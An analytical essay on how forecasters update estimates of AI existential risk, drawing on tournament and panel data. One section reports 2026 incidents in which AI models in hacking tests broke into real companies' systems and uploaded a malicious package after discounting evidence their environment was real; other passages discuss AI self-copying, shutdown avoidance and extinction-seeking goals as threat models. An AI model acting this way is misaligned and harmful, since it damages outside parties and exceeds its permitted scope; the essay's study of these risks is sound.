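
A forecast that hasn't moved for years isn't necessarily stubborn. The evidence since then may have been equally likely whether or not AI is dangerous, which gives it a likelihood ratio of one. Or the forecaster may have expected it. If U is the catastrophe and C is some event that might happen first, a consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U, given C) + P(not C) × P(U, given not C)

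Today's forecast is already an average of the forecasts that would follow each outcome, weighted by their probabilities. If U is the event being forecast and C is another event, P(U, given C) therefore can't be higher than P(U)/P(C). A forecaster who gave C a 90% chance can raise their forecast of U by at most a ninth of its previous value when C happens.

The same rule limits how often a skeptic can expect to be persuaded. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise it above 1%. For evidence that would raise it to 20%, the limit is 0.5%.

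Large changes also take strong evidence. Going from the superforecasters' 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% requires a likelihood ratio of about 8, and going from the skeptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% requires

(0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.0012/0.9988) ≈ 208

Three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, would be enough for the first move. The second would take eight, and truly independent evidence is hard to find.

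A forecaster has most clearly failed to update when they name an event that would raise their forecast, the event happens, and the forecast doesn't change. Repeated revisions in the same direction are another warning sign, because a forecaster who can tell that their next revision will be upward should already have raised their forecast.

### How little debate moved anyone

Neither side in the XPT materially changed the other's views in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a result by the game theorist Robert Aumann that helps explain why this is surprising. Two rational people who start with the same priors must have the same current probability if each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This is because each person's probability is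 evidence about what that person has seen.

The assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and it fails here because the skeptics and the concerned group disagreed from the start about which claim was extraordinary. Their lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either side was irrational.

Karger and colleagues suspect that people were looking for confirmation. Their evidence concerns the most worried participants, who made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and who overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This is a reason to distrust some of the highest numbers, but it is little help in judging whether superforecasters updated properly.

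The 2023 study had a similar result. The journal Risk Analysis published a version of it in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, equivalent to seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.3 in the other direction.

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo. The concerned group moved more consistently, with six people lowering their forecasts and nobody raising them.

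Other people who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said the experience had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory had turned out to hold under different conditions. Most of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, but nobody can run one on human extinction.

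### What skeptics said would change their minds

The 2023 participants proposed about 250 events that might change someone's forecast, and the institute turned the most promising into questions. Nearly all of these had a 2030 deadline. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table shows the skeptics' medians for eight of the events.

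| Event by 2030 | Chance of it happening | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI disasters within three years, the second about ten times as bad | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| An AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
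| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

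The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always fit the averaging rule exactly.

The second event is the best test of whether skeptics respond to evidence. It occurs if METR, a group that checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization concludes that the best models can do all three things in realistic conditions. The median skeptic's forecast would then rise from about 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about ten. That is a large update, but the forecast would still be far below the concerned group's. Reaching 20% would take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25.

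The concerned group's forecast would change much less in proportion than the skeptics'. Their median was 25% if evaluators made the finding and 23% if they didn't. Many of them already expected AI to develop these abilities, and some thought that catching them by 2030 would show that the evaluations were working.

But they also thought they would almost certainly never have to respond, because they gave the finding only a 1% chance. The concerned group gave it 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a forecaster could learn from each question by the expected improvement in their logarithmic score. If the forecast is *p* before the answer and *q* after it, the gain is

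*q* × ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

which the method then averages over the possible answers. For a skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is about 0.014. Since the skeptic gives this a 1% chance, the expected gain is only about 0.00014, less than 2% of what they would expect to gain from a crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe happens.

If the concerned group is right about how likely the finding is, the skeptics will learn far more than they expect. Recalculating the skeptics' median score with the concerned group's estimates makes the question about 120 times as informative for them.

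The exact sizes of these updates are unreliable. Participants answered two of the questions twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. In the quick answers, the median skeptic gave 0.25% after the evaluators' finding and 0.32% after the two disasters. The slower answers were 1% and 1.3%, about four times as high. Participants also considered each event separately, so we don't know what they would think if several happened together.

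### Skeptics who would barely move

Some skeptics would hardly change their forecasts even in response to the evaluators' finding. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance, much higher than the median skeptic did, but would have raised their forecast only from 0.20% to 0.22%. The averaging rule would have allowed it to rise more than sixfold, so the change was small because Blake thought the finding had little bearing on extinction, not because Blake already expected it.

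James held a similar view, arguing that the AI might only barely have the three abilities and that having them isn't the same as using them in the outside world. James added that the finding wouldn't show that the AI could improve itself or that its actions would harm anyone. These are reasonable objections to treating the finding as proof of danger, but they don't explain why it should count for almost nothing, since it would be much harder for an AI to cause a catastrophe without these abilities.

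Blake's case also shows that new evidence can push two people further apart. Yael, on the concerned side, started at 22.9% and would have moved to 30.5% if evaluators made the finding or 19.4% if they didn't. The gap between Blake and Yael, about 23 percentage points, would grow to about 30 with the finding and shrink to about 19 without it. On average, the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement, mostly because Yael would be less worried without the finding. This was still one of the best questions in the study for bringing the groups together.

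For other events, participants disagreed about which way to update. One question asked about world economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070. Of the 22 participants, ten would raise their forecast of the risk after such growth, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. Evidence can't settle a disagreement between two people if it would raise one person's forecast and lower the other's.

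Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that a forecaster's expectations can affect what they imagine when they read a question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may read "an AI resists being shut down" and picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic may picture an event that only technically counts. After a real event, the skeptic could likewise decide that it isn't the kind they had in mind. This would be a failure to update, and it would be hard to detect because every event has some unusual details.

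### Waiting for other superforecasters

The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. If, by 2030, the median XPT superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate to 1%, and otherwise they would lower it to 0.02%.

A skeptic who accepted the new superforecaster median would move to an estimate of at least 5%, so even this question would bring most skeptics only part of the way. The superforecasters would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14 to move from 0.38% to 5%.

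Rosenberg and colleagues think the skeptics were probably treating their peers as a source of information. If people whose judgment you trust have all become more worried, they have probably learned something important. This reasoning is sensible, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade the first superforecasters to change their minds. It could also delay changes across the group if many of them are waiting for the rest.

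The skeptics had much less confidence in the other side's experts. Seven of the nine who answered wouldn't have changed their forecast if at least three of five prominent alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. Gus said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". For the concerned group, this was the most informative question with a 2030 deadline, and a yes would have moved its median forecast to 6%. The concerned group also said they would become more worried if superforecasters became more worried, so the skeptics were the more distrustful side.

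The skeptics weren't unusually closed to evidence overall. The median skeptic would expect their own best question to provide 9.5% of the information a crystal ball would, compared with 5.3% for the median concerned participant. The skeptics' expected changes look tiny mainly because their forecasts were tiny.

### What has changed since 2025

LEAP follows forecasters over time, but they spend far less time on it than the skeptics spent in 2023. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts took a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

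The best evidence of a change comes from a question that the panel answered twice, in the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026. The panel forecast how AI will rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

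Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the average level expected by people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters strongly believe that the world changes slowly, but they revised their forecasts of AI's impact enough to close about half of their gap with the experts in nine months. In 2025, 38% of them thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade, the most common choice. By 2026, the most common choice was technology of the century, at 43%. They now give a 23% chance that AI will rank with agriculture and an 8.5% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans, close to the experts' 24% and 11%.

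It's hard to say whether superforecasters revised enough. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI benchmark results had already exceeded most panelists' near-term expectations by the end of 2025, so some upward revision was due. A single revision can't show a pattern, but if their forecasts rise again in each of the next few surveys, it will suggest they are reacting too slowly each time.

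One measure already shows signs of this. METR tracks the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Superforecasters expected the best result at the end of 2026 to be 3.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

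Superforecasters now expect artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it exists before 2100. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. LEAP has only one set of forecasts on this question, so it can't show whether views have changed. The skeptics of 2023 had already given a 90% chance to something similar by 2100 without expecting it to lead to a catastrophe.

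Superforecasters could keep raising their estimates of AI's importance without raising their risk forecasts, because a technology can be very important without being very dangerous. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

Superforecasters do expect serious accidents. In the next survey, which closed in June 2026, they gave a 70% chance of a deadly or very costly AI-driven event by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters and experts both think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about these smaller disasters, so general optimism about AI cannot explain their low extinction forecasts.

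The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP gives the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, but not the superforecasters', so it's unclear from the summary whether the superforecasters have moved from the 2.13% they gave in 2022. The experts' median was 5%, well below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT. That doesn't mean experts have become less worried, because the two studies surveyed different experts. LEAP's include economists and industry leaders, while the XPT recruited partly through groups that work on extinction risk.

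The experts' forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves, and so do biology specialists' forecasts about their own field. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Both groups have said in advance that faster progress should raise their forecasts about fivefold, so researchers can later check whether it does.

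### The 2026 break-ins

The skeptics had asked for real examples of dangerous AI behavior instead of theoretical arguments. In September 2026, Anthropic described four possible examples in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

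Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

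These incidents don't meet the condition that would have moved the median skeptic's forecast to 1%. Breaking into a computer isn't the same as copying oneself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and the condition requires evaluators to find all three. The incidents also fall far short of the two-disaster condition, which starts at 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The incidents come closer to meeting the condition about developers disabling a power-seeking AI, because its qualifying behaviors include autonomous hacking. But the testers had asked the models to hack something, so it's debatable whether the hacking was autonomous. The condition also requires developers to try to disable or destroy the system because of what it did. Even if the incidents had met this condition, the median skeptic's forecast would have moved only to 0.20%. Another question was about whether a model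 could deceive human experts over a sustained period, and Anthropic's finding of no concealment is evidence against that.

A skeptic could therefore leave their forecast almost unchanged without breaking any commitment made in 2023. But the formal conditions are only examples of evidence that might matter, and the incidents should still affect the forecast somewhat. They show that capable models can do real damage by pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly, without any hostile goal. If a skeptic thought such incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, their forecast should rise from 0.12% to 0.24%. The same likelihood ratio should raise a concerned participant's forecast from 20% to 33%.

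The LEAP risk survey can't show how superforecasters reacted, because it closed seven weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure on July 30.

AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by November 2026, an event in the skeptics' table to which the median skeptic had given a 20% chance. In LEAP's early surveys, experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The skeptics had said that this event would raise their estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%, so a skeptic who barely reacted to the news was consistent. Critics can still argue that the likelihood ratio should have been higher, since the achievement suggests that AI will reach dangerous levels of ability sooner.

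### What AI models forecast

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk forecasts made by AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of four models' forecasts. The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

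The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares their forecasts from September 10 with those LEAP's experts gave in May and June. A catastrophe again means the death of at least about 10% of humanity.

| Event | AI models | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
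| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecast for AI catastrophe by 2100 is also far above the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. Yet in July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting benchmark. If equally accurate forecasters can give 2% and 12%, short-range accuracy doesn't naturally lead to a low estimate of AI risk. The comparison is imperfect because the models had four more years of evidence, including the recent break-ins.

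There is also no good reason to think that 12.3% is right. ForecastBench can score only questions that have resolved, so the models' accuracy on extremely unlikely events and distant dates is as untested as the superforecasters'. The models were also trained on human writing and can look up published risk estimates during their research, so a model may agree with a worried expert only because it has read the expert's arguments.

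Taking the median of four models does little to reduce shared errors, because only two companies built them. The models' forecasts also differ. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5's forecast was 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. The odds differ by a factor of about five, compared with a factor of three between the models' median and the experts'.

The weekly forecasts may be more useful for studying updates than for measuring the risk itself. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks the models how their forecasts would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed that capabilities six months later would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers can check within months whether the models raise their estimates by that much when progress is that fast, but they will have to wait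 until 2030 to check most of the skeptics' answers in the same way.

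## How much of the gap with AI experts do these priors explain?

Expecting slow change may explain about half of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT. The belief that some people would survive a catastrophe explains roughly a sixth of the gap in forecasts of extinction by 2100. The two shares overlap, because slow change also makes survival more likely. The gap was far larger in the 2023 study, and both priors leave most of it unexplained. These are rough estimates from group medians, and no study seems to have directly measured the effect of forecasters' priors.

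### Catastrophe and extinction

An extinction forecast has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given catastrophe)

The superforecasters' XPT medians for AI by 2100 were 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, which implies an 18% chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, which implies a 25% chance. The experts' forecast of catastrophe was therefore 5.6 times as high, but their implied chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction was only 1.4 times as high. Together, these two differences make the experts' extinction forecast about 8 times as high.

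Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which gives each part a share of the gap. The catastrophe forecasts account for ln 5.6 / ln 7.9, or 84% of the gap, and beliefs about survivors account for the other 16%. If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 25% chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, their extinction forecast would have risen only from 0.38% to 0.53%.

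Superforecasters relied much more on the expectation that some people would survive when they assessed nuclear war than when they assessed AI. Hadshar gives their medians as 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction, which implies that fewer than 2% of nuclear catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. They considered an AI catastrophe about ten times as likely to end that way, so they weren't simply applying humanity's record of recovery to AI.

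Dividing one median by another can mislead, because the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on the other. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 2% and 10% for catastrophe and, in the same order, 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.2% for extinction. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, and dividing them gives a 10% chance of extinction after a catastrophe. But the forecasters' individual ratios are 90%, 5% and 2%, with a median of 5%.

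The 16 superforecasters who were best at guessing other people's forecasts gave a median of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters. But their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. They seem to have thought extinction had about a 5% chance if a catastrophe happened. Differing beliefs about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe explain nearly half of the gap between this group's extinction forecasts and those of the AI experts as a whole.

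A better method would calculate each person's ratio and then take the median. Rosenberg and colleagues quote enough of Blake's forecasts to do this for one skeptic. Blake gave a 1.5% chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity within five years, and a 0.20% chance of an existential catastrophe, a ratio of 13%. That is close to the 12% implied by the skeptics' medians, though one person's forecasts can't show how much the ratios vary. Beliefs about what happens after such a disaster account for about a third of the gap between the two groups in that study.

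### A gap that shrinks with time

The ratio between AI experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts in the XPT varies widely from one date to another. If the two groups agreed about when AI will become dangerous and disagreed only about how dangerous it will be, that ratio would be about the same at every date.

| By | Experts' catastrophe forecast, as a multiple of superforecasters' | Extinction given catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction given catastrophe, AI experts | Experts' extinction forecast, as a multiple of superforecasters' |
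|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 | 1% | 6% | 200 |
| 2050 | 7 | 4% | 22% | 37 |
| 2100 | 5.6 | 18% | 25% | 8 |

The 2030 figures are shaky because the superforecasters' extinction forecast was only one in a million. But the gap also shrinks by a factor of more than four between 2050 and 2100, as we would expect if superforecasters foresee the same dangers as AI experts, but later.

The superforecasters' implied chance of extinction after a catastrophe rises from 4% by 2050 to 18% by 2100. They seem to think AI systems late in the century will be much better at killing everyone than earlier ones. Beliefs about whether anyone would survive a catastrophe explain almost half of the gap with AI experts for 2050 but only a sixth for 2100, so how much superforecasters rely on human resilience depends on how fast they think AI will advance.

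A survey after the tournament tested timing more directly by asking participants to forecast extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The first row below gives the XPT forecasts of the 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts who answered this survey.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
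| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 closes only about a fifth of the gap on the logarithmic scale. Adding another century brings the total to about 60%. Superforecasters apparently expected a long delay between the arrival of AGI and the worst of the danger, while experts placed most of the risk in the first 30 years.

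The first two rows aren't fully comparable. Hadshar treats all of these as forecasts of extinction from AI, but the follow-up question just said "human extinction", so some participants may have included nuclear war and other causes. The superforecasters' 1% is the same as their XPT forecast for extinction from any cause, so assuming AGI may have hardly changed their view. The second and third rows used the same wording, which makes the drop from 6 to 2.3 more trustworthy. But if participants included other causes, some of that drop may have nothing to do with AI.

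### What the skeptics expected instead

The 2023 study has more detail on timing because one participant suggested a survey about the long-term effects of AI. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But they disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

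The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, just as self-driving cars handled ordinary driving long before they could handle everything. AI's physical abilities might lag far behind its mental ones. Two skeptics doubted that AI could learn enough from text, and said they would change their views if it could learn from sensory data as humans do. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

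The survey also asked what the world would look like in 2100, including well-being, measured by how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10. That rating was about 5.7 in 2020–22.

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI not developed | 10% | 12% |
| Developed but not widely used | 20.4% | 4% |
| Widely used, well-being between 4 and 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
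| Widely used, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse | 4% | 2% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through AI without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |
| Population halved, no extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction caused by AI (three routes added together) | 0.06% | 15.5% |

The first three outcomes are the most like today's world. The skeptics' medians for them add up to 56%, and the concerned group's to 26%. The concerned group also gave nearly three times as high a probability to a world with very high well-being. The skeptics therefore expected less change for better or worse, which is what a status-quo prior would produce. If they had simply believed that AI was safe, they should have been more hopeful than the concerned group.

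That prior, the expectation of a fairly normal world, explains about a fifth of the gap in extinction forecasts on a logarithmic scale. If we rule out the three outcomes most like today and scale up the others to make up the difference, the skeptics' chance of extinction rises from 0.06% to about 0.3%, and the concerned group's from 15.5% to about 25%. The ratio between the two forecasts falls from about 260 to about 90. This is a rough estimate because the medians don't add up to 100%.

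### Explosive growth

The skeptics' median probability that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070 was 2%, while the concerned participants' was 43%. The two groups' forecasts didn't overlap, as the highest from a skeptic was 11.2% and the lowest from a concerned participant was 15%.

Across all 22 participants, forecasts of explosive growth correlated strongly (0.72) with forecasts of existential catastrophe. But the institute had chosen people from opposite ends of the debate, so anything that separates the groups will correlate with their risk forecasts, whether or not it causes the difference.

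We can test the connection by giving one person the other side's growth forecast and leaving the rest of their beliefs alone. Ash was one of the two skeptics to whom growth mattered most. Ash gave it a 2% chance, and put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1% overall and 0.5% if the growth happened. With the concerned group's 43%, Ash's forecast would be

43% × 0.5% + 57% × 0.09% ≈ 0.27%

Ash's forecast would almost triple but remain far below the concerned group's 20%. Another skeptic, Dean, would have become less worried after explosive growth, and four others wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

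If concerned participants adopted the skeptics' 2% probability of explosive growth, some of their forecasts would fall and others would rise. Vincent put the risk at 60% with explosive growth and 13.9% without it, so that forecast would fall from 30% to about 15%. Stella's would rise from 10% to about 19%. The question counted only output from AI under human control, and Stella thought explosive growth would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Expecting slower growth therefore doesn't reliably make people less worried about AI.

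### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts look much more alike over a longer period. Both groups estimated the chance of at least one of six bad outcomes: the three routes to extinction, a halving of the population, and the two kinds of very low well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
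| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a total risk of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger concludes that both groups worry about AI but disagree strongly about when the trouble will come. The concerned group expected one dangerous period, after which humanity would be either ruined or fairly safe, while the skeptics expected the danger to be spread over many centuries.

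Timing is clearly part of the disagreement, but the thousand-year totals don't show that the groups agree about extinction. Before 2100, extinction made up less than 1% of the skeptics' probability of a bad outcome and about 44% of the concerned group's. If those shares stayed the same for a thousand years, the skeptics would put extinction at about 0.24% and the concerned group at about 18%, roughly 75 times as high. The skeptics' share might well grow, since they thought an AI would need a long time to kill everyone. But the survey's questions about later centuries combined all six outcomes, so we can't tell by how much.

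The skeptics' forecasts also rise less steeply than their arguments about slow change might suggest. They put the chance of AI causing serious harm at 7.6% before 2100, or about 0.10% a year, and at 12% in the following century, or about 0.12% a year. But they expected very little of this century's harm to be extinction.

### What an AI would want

The remaining gap is mostly about what happens when an AI causes harm without human direction. For outcomes in which such an AI causes extinction or very low well-being by 2100, the skeptics' medians add up to about 2.5% and the concerned group's to 16%, about six times as much. Extinction makes up 94% of the concerned group's total but only about 1% of the skeptics', who put nearly all of theirs on very low well-being.

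A general belief that things usually turn out fine can't explain the gap, because the skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned group to both kinds of very low well-being. The two groups differed most on the probability of AI intentionally causing extinction, for which the concerned group's median was several hundred times the skeptics'.

The skeptics thought that an AI could have any of a huge number of goals, few of which would require killing everyone. Dean argued that deceiving people uses up resources and makes a system perform worse. Ash compared violence to hunting, where predators choose their targets carefully because every attack is risky. Blake wondered why an AI that could live forever would be in a hurry.

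The study's moderator suggested two reasons. The expanding universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and humans who had built one powerful AI might build a rival. Stella added that someone would eventually give a highly capable AI a goal with no natural limit, and that safer systems might be too restricted to stop it.

These arguments also contain priors, but different ones from those based on humanity's survival or the pace of change. The skeptics started from how few goals involve human extinction, while the concerned group started from how many goals an AI could pursue better with more resources and no opposition. There are no historical examples of advanced AIs choosing goals, so neither group could check its starting point against a base rate.

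### A general outlook or a view of AI?

Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological risks and nuclear weapons use. The experts' extinction forecasts for nuclear war were seven or eight times the superforecasters', about the same ratio as for AI. Different expectations about AI progress can hardly explain the gap over nuclear war.

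Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. That would be a prior in the sense used here. It fits the two groups' close agreement on natural extinction, where a long record limits what anyone can reasonably believe. But the same correlation would appear if some people report lower probabilities whenever an event seems remote. It could also appear if people choose to study the dangers that already worry them.

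Other explanations of the gap imply different results. If the gap comes from who joins expert panels, AI researchers chosen at random should be much closer to superforecasters than the XPT's volunteers were. If people defer to their own communities, the gap should be smaller before they see their colleagues' forecasts. If technical knowledge matters, teaching it should bring the groups closer together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the least concerned of 111 AI experts knew the least about AI safety concepts, though worried people may read more about safety. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, expert answers are sensitive to question wording. If wording causes the gap, rewording should change the ratio between the groups' forecasts and not just raise or lower both. If priors are the main cause, the gap should remain after all four changes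 and shrink when forecasters start from different priors.

### How to measure the effect of priors

Researchers can't tell from a forecast how much of it came from the prior. Someone could reach the superforecasters' odds of about 1 to 262 by starting there and seeing no useful evidence, or by starting at 1 to 2,620 and seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten. By the time the XPT began, its participants had spent years forming views about the past and about AI.

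The two groups also differ in training, friends, jobs and reading, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause of the gap. Even individual changes of mind are hard to interpret. One skeptic doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher. Another kept changing the number of zeros in their forecast, at one point "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

An experiment could do better by randomly assigning forecasters different reference classes. Field used a similar design for arguments about AI safety. Each participant rated nine statements, read one of four texts, and then rated the same statements again. One of the texts, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk, served as a baseline.

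To test how much these priors explain the gap, researchers could recruit superforecasters and AI experts and randomly divide each group into three. One third would read about past technologies, none of which caused human extinction. Another third would read about mammals that died out after humans arrived. The rest would read something unrelated. Everyone would then say what starting probability the past suggests, read the same evidence about AI, and forecast the probability of catastrophe and of extinction by 2100 and by 2200.

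The results would show how much of a change in the starting probability carries through to the final forecast. Suppose, on the logarithmic scale of odds, that half of it does. Suppose also that without a historical reading, superforecasters start at 0.5% and experts at 2%. Their starting odds differ by a factor of about 4 and their XPT forecasts by a factor of about 8, so the share of the gap due to these priors would be

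0.5 × ln 4 / ln 8 ≈ 33%

The two starting probabilities and the one-half are invented, but the experiment would measure all three. It could also separate priors from the other explanations, for example by randomly choosing which participants see colleagues' forecasts and which answer in odds instead of percentages.

The main difficulty would be finding enough superforecasters. If the typical forecaster's odds changed by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction for unrelated reasons, researchers would need nearly 100 people for each reading to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that multiplied the odds by 1.5. The XPT had 89 superforecasters in total. With about 30 for each reading, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect that at least doubled the odds.

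Participants might also copy a number from their reading without accepting the comparison behind it. To check for this, some participants could read a text that gives a percentage of the same size about something irrelevant, such as how often restaurants fail. If their extinction forecasts moved just as much, the experiment would have measured suggestibility instead of priors.
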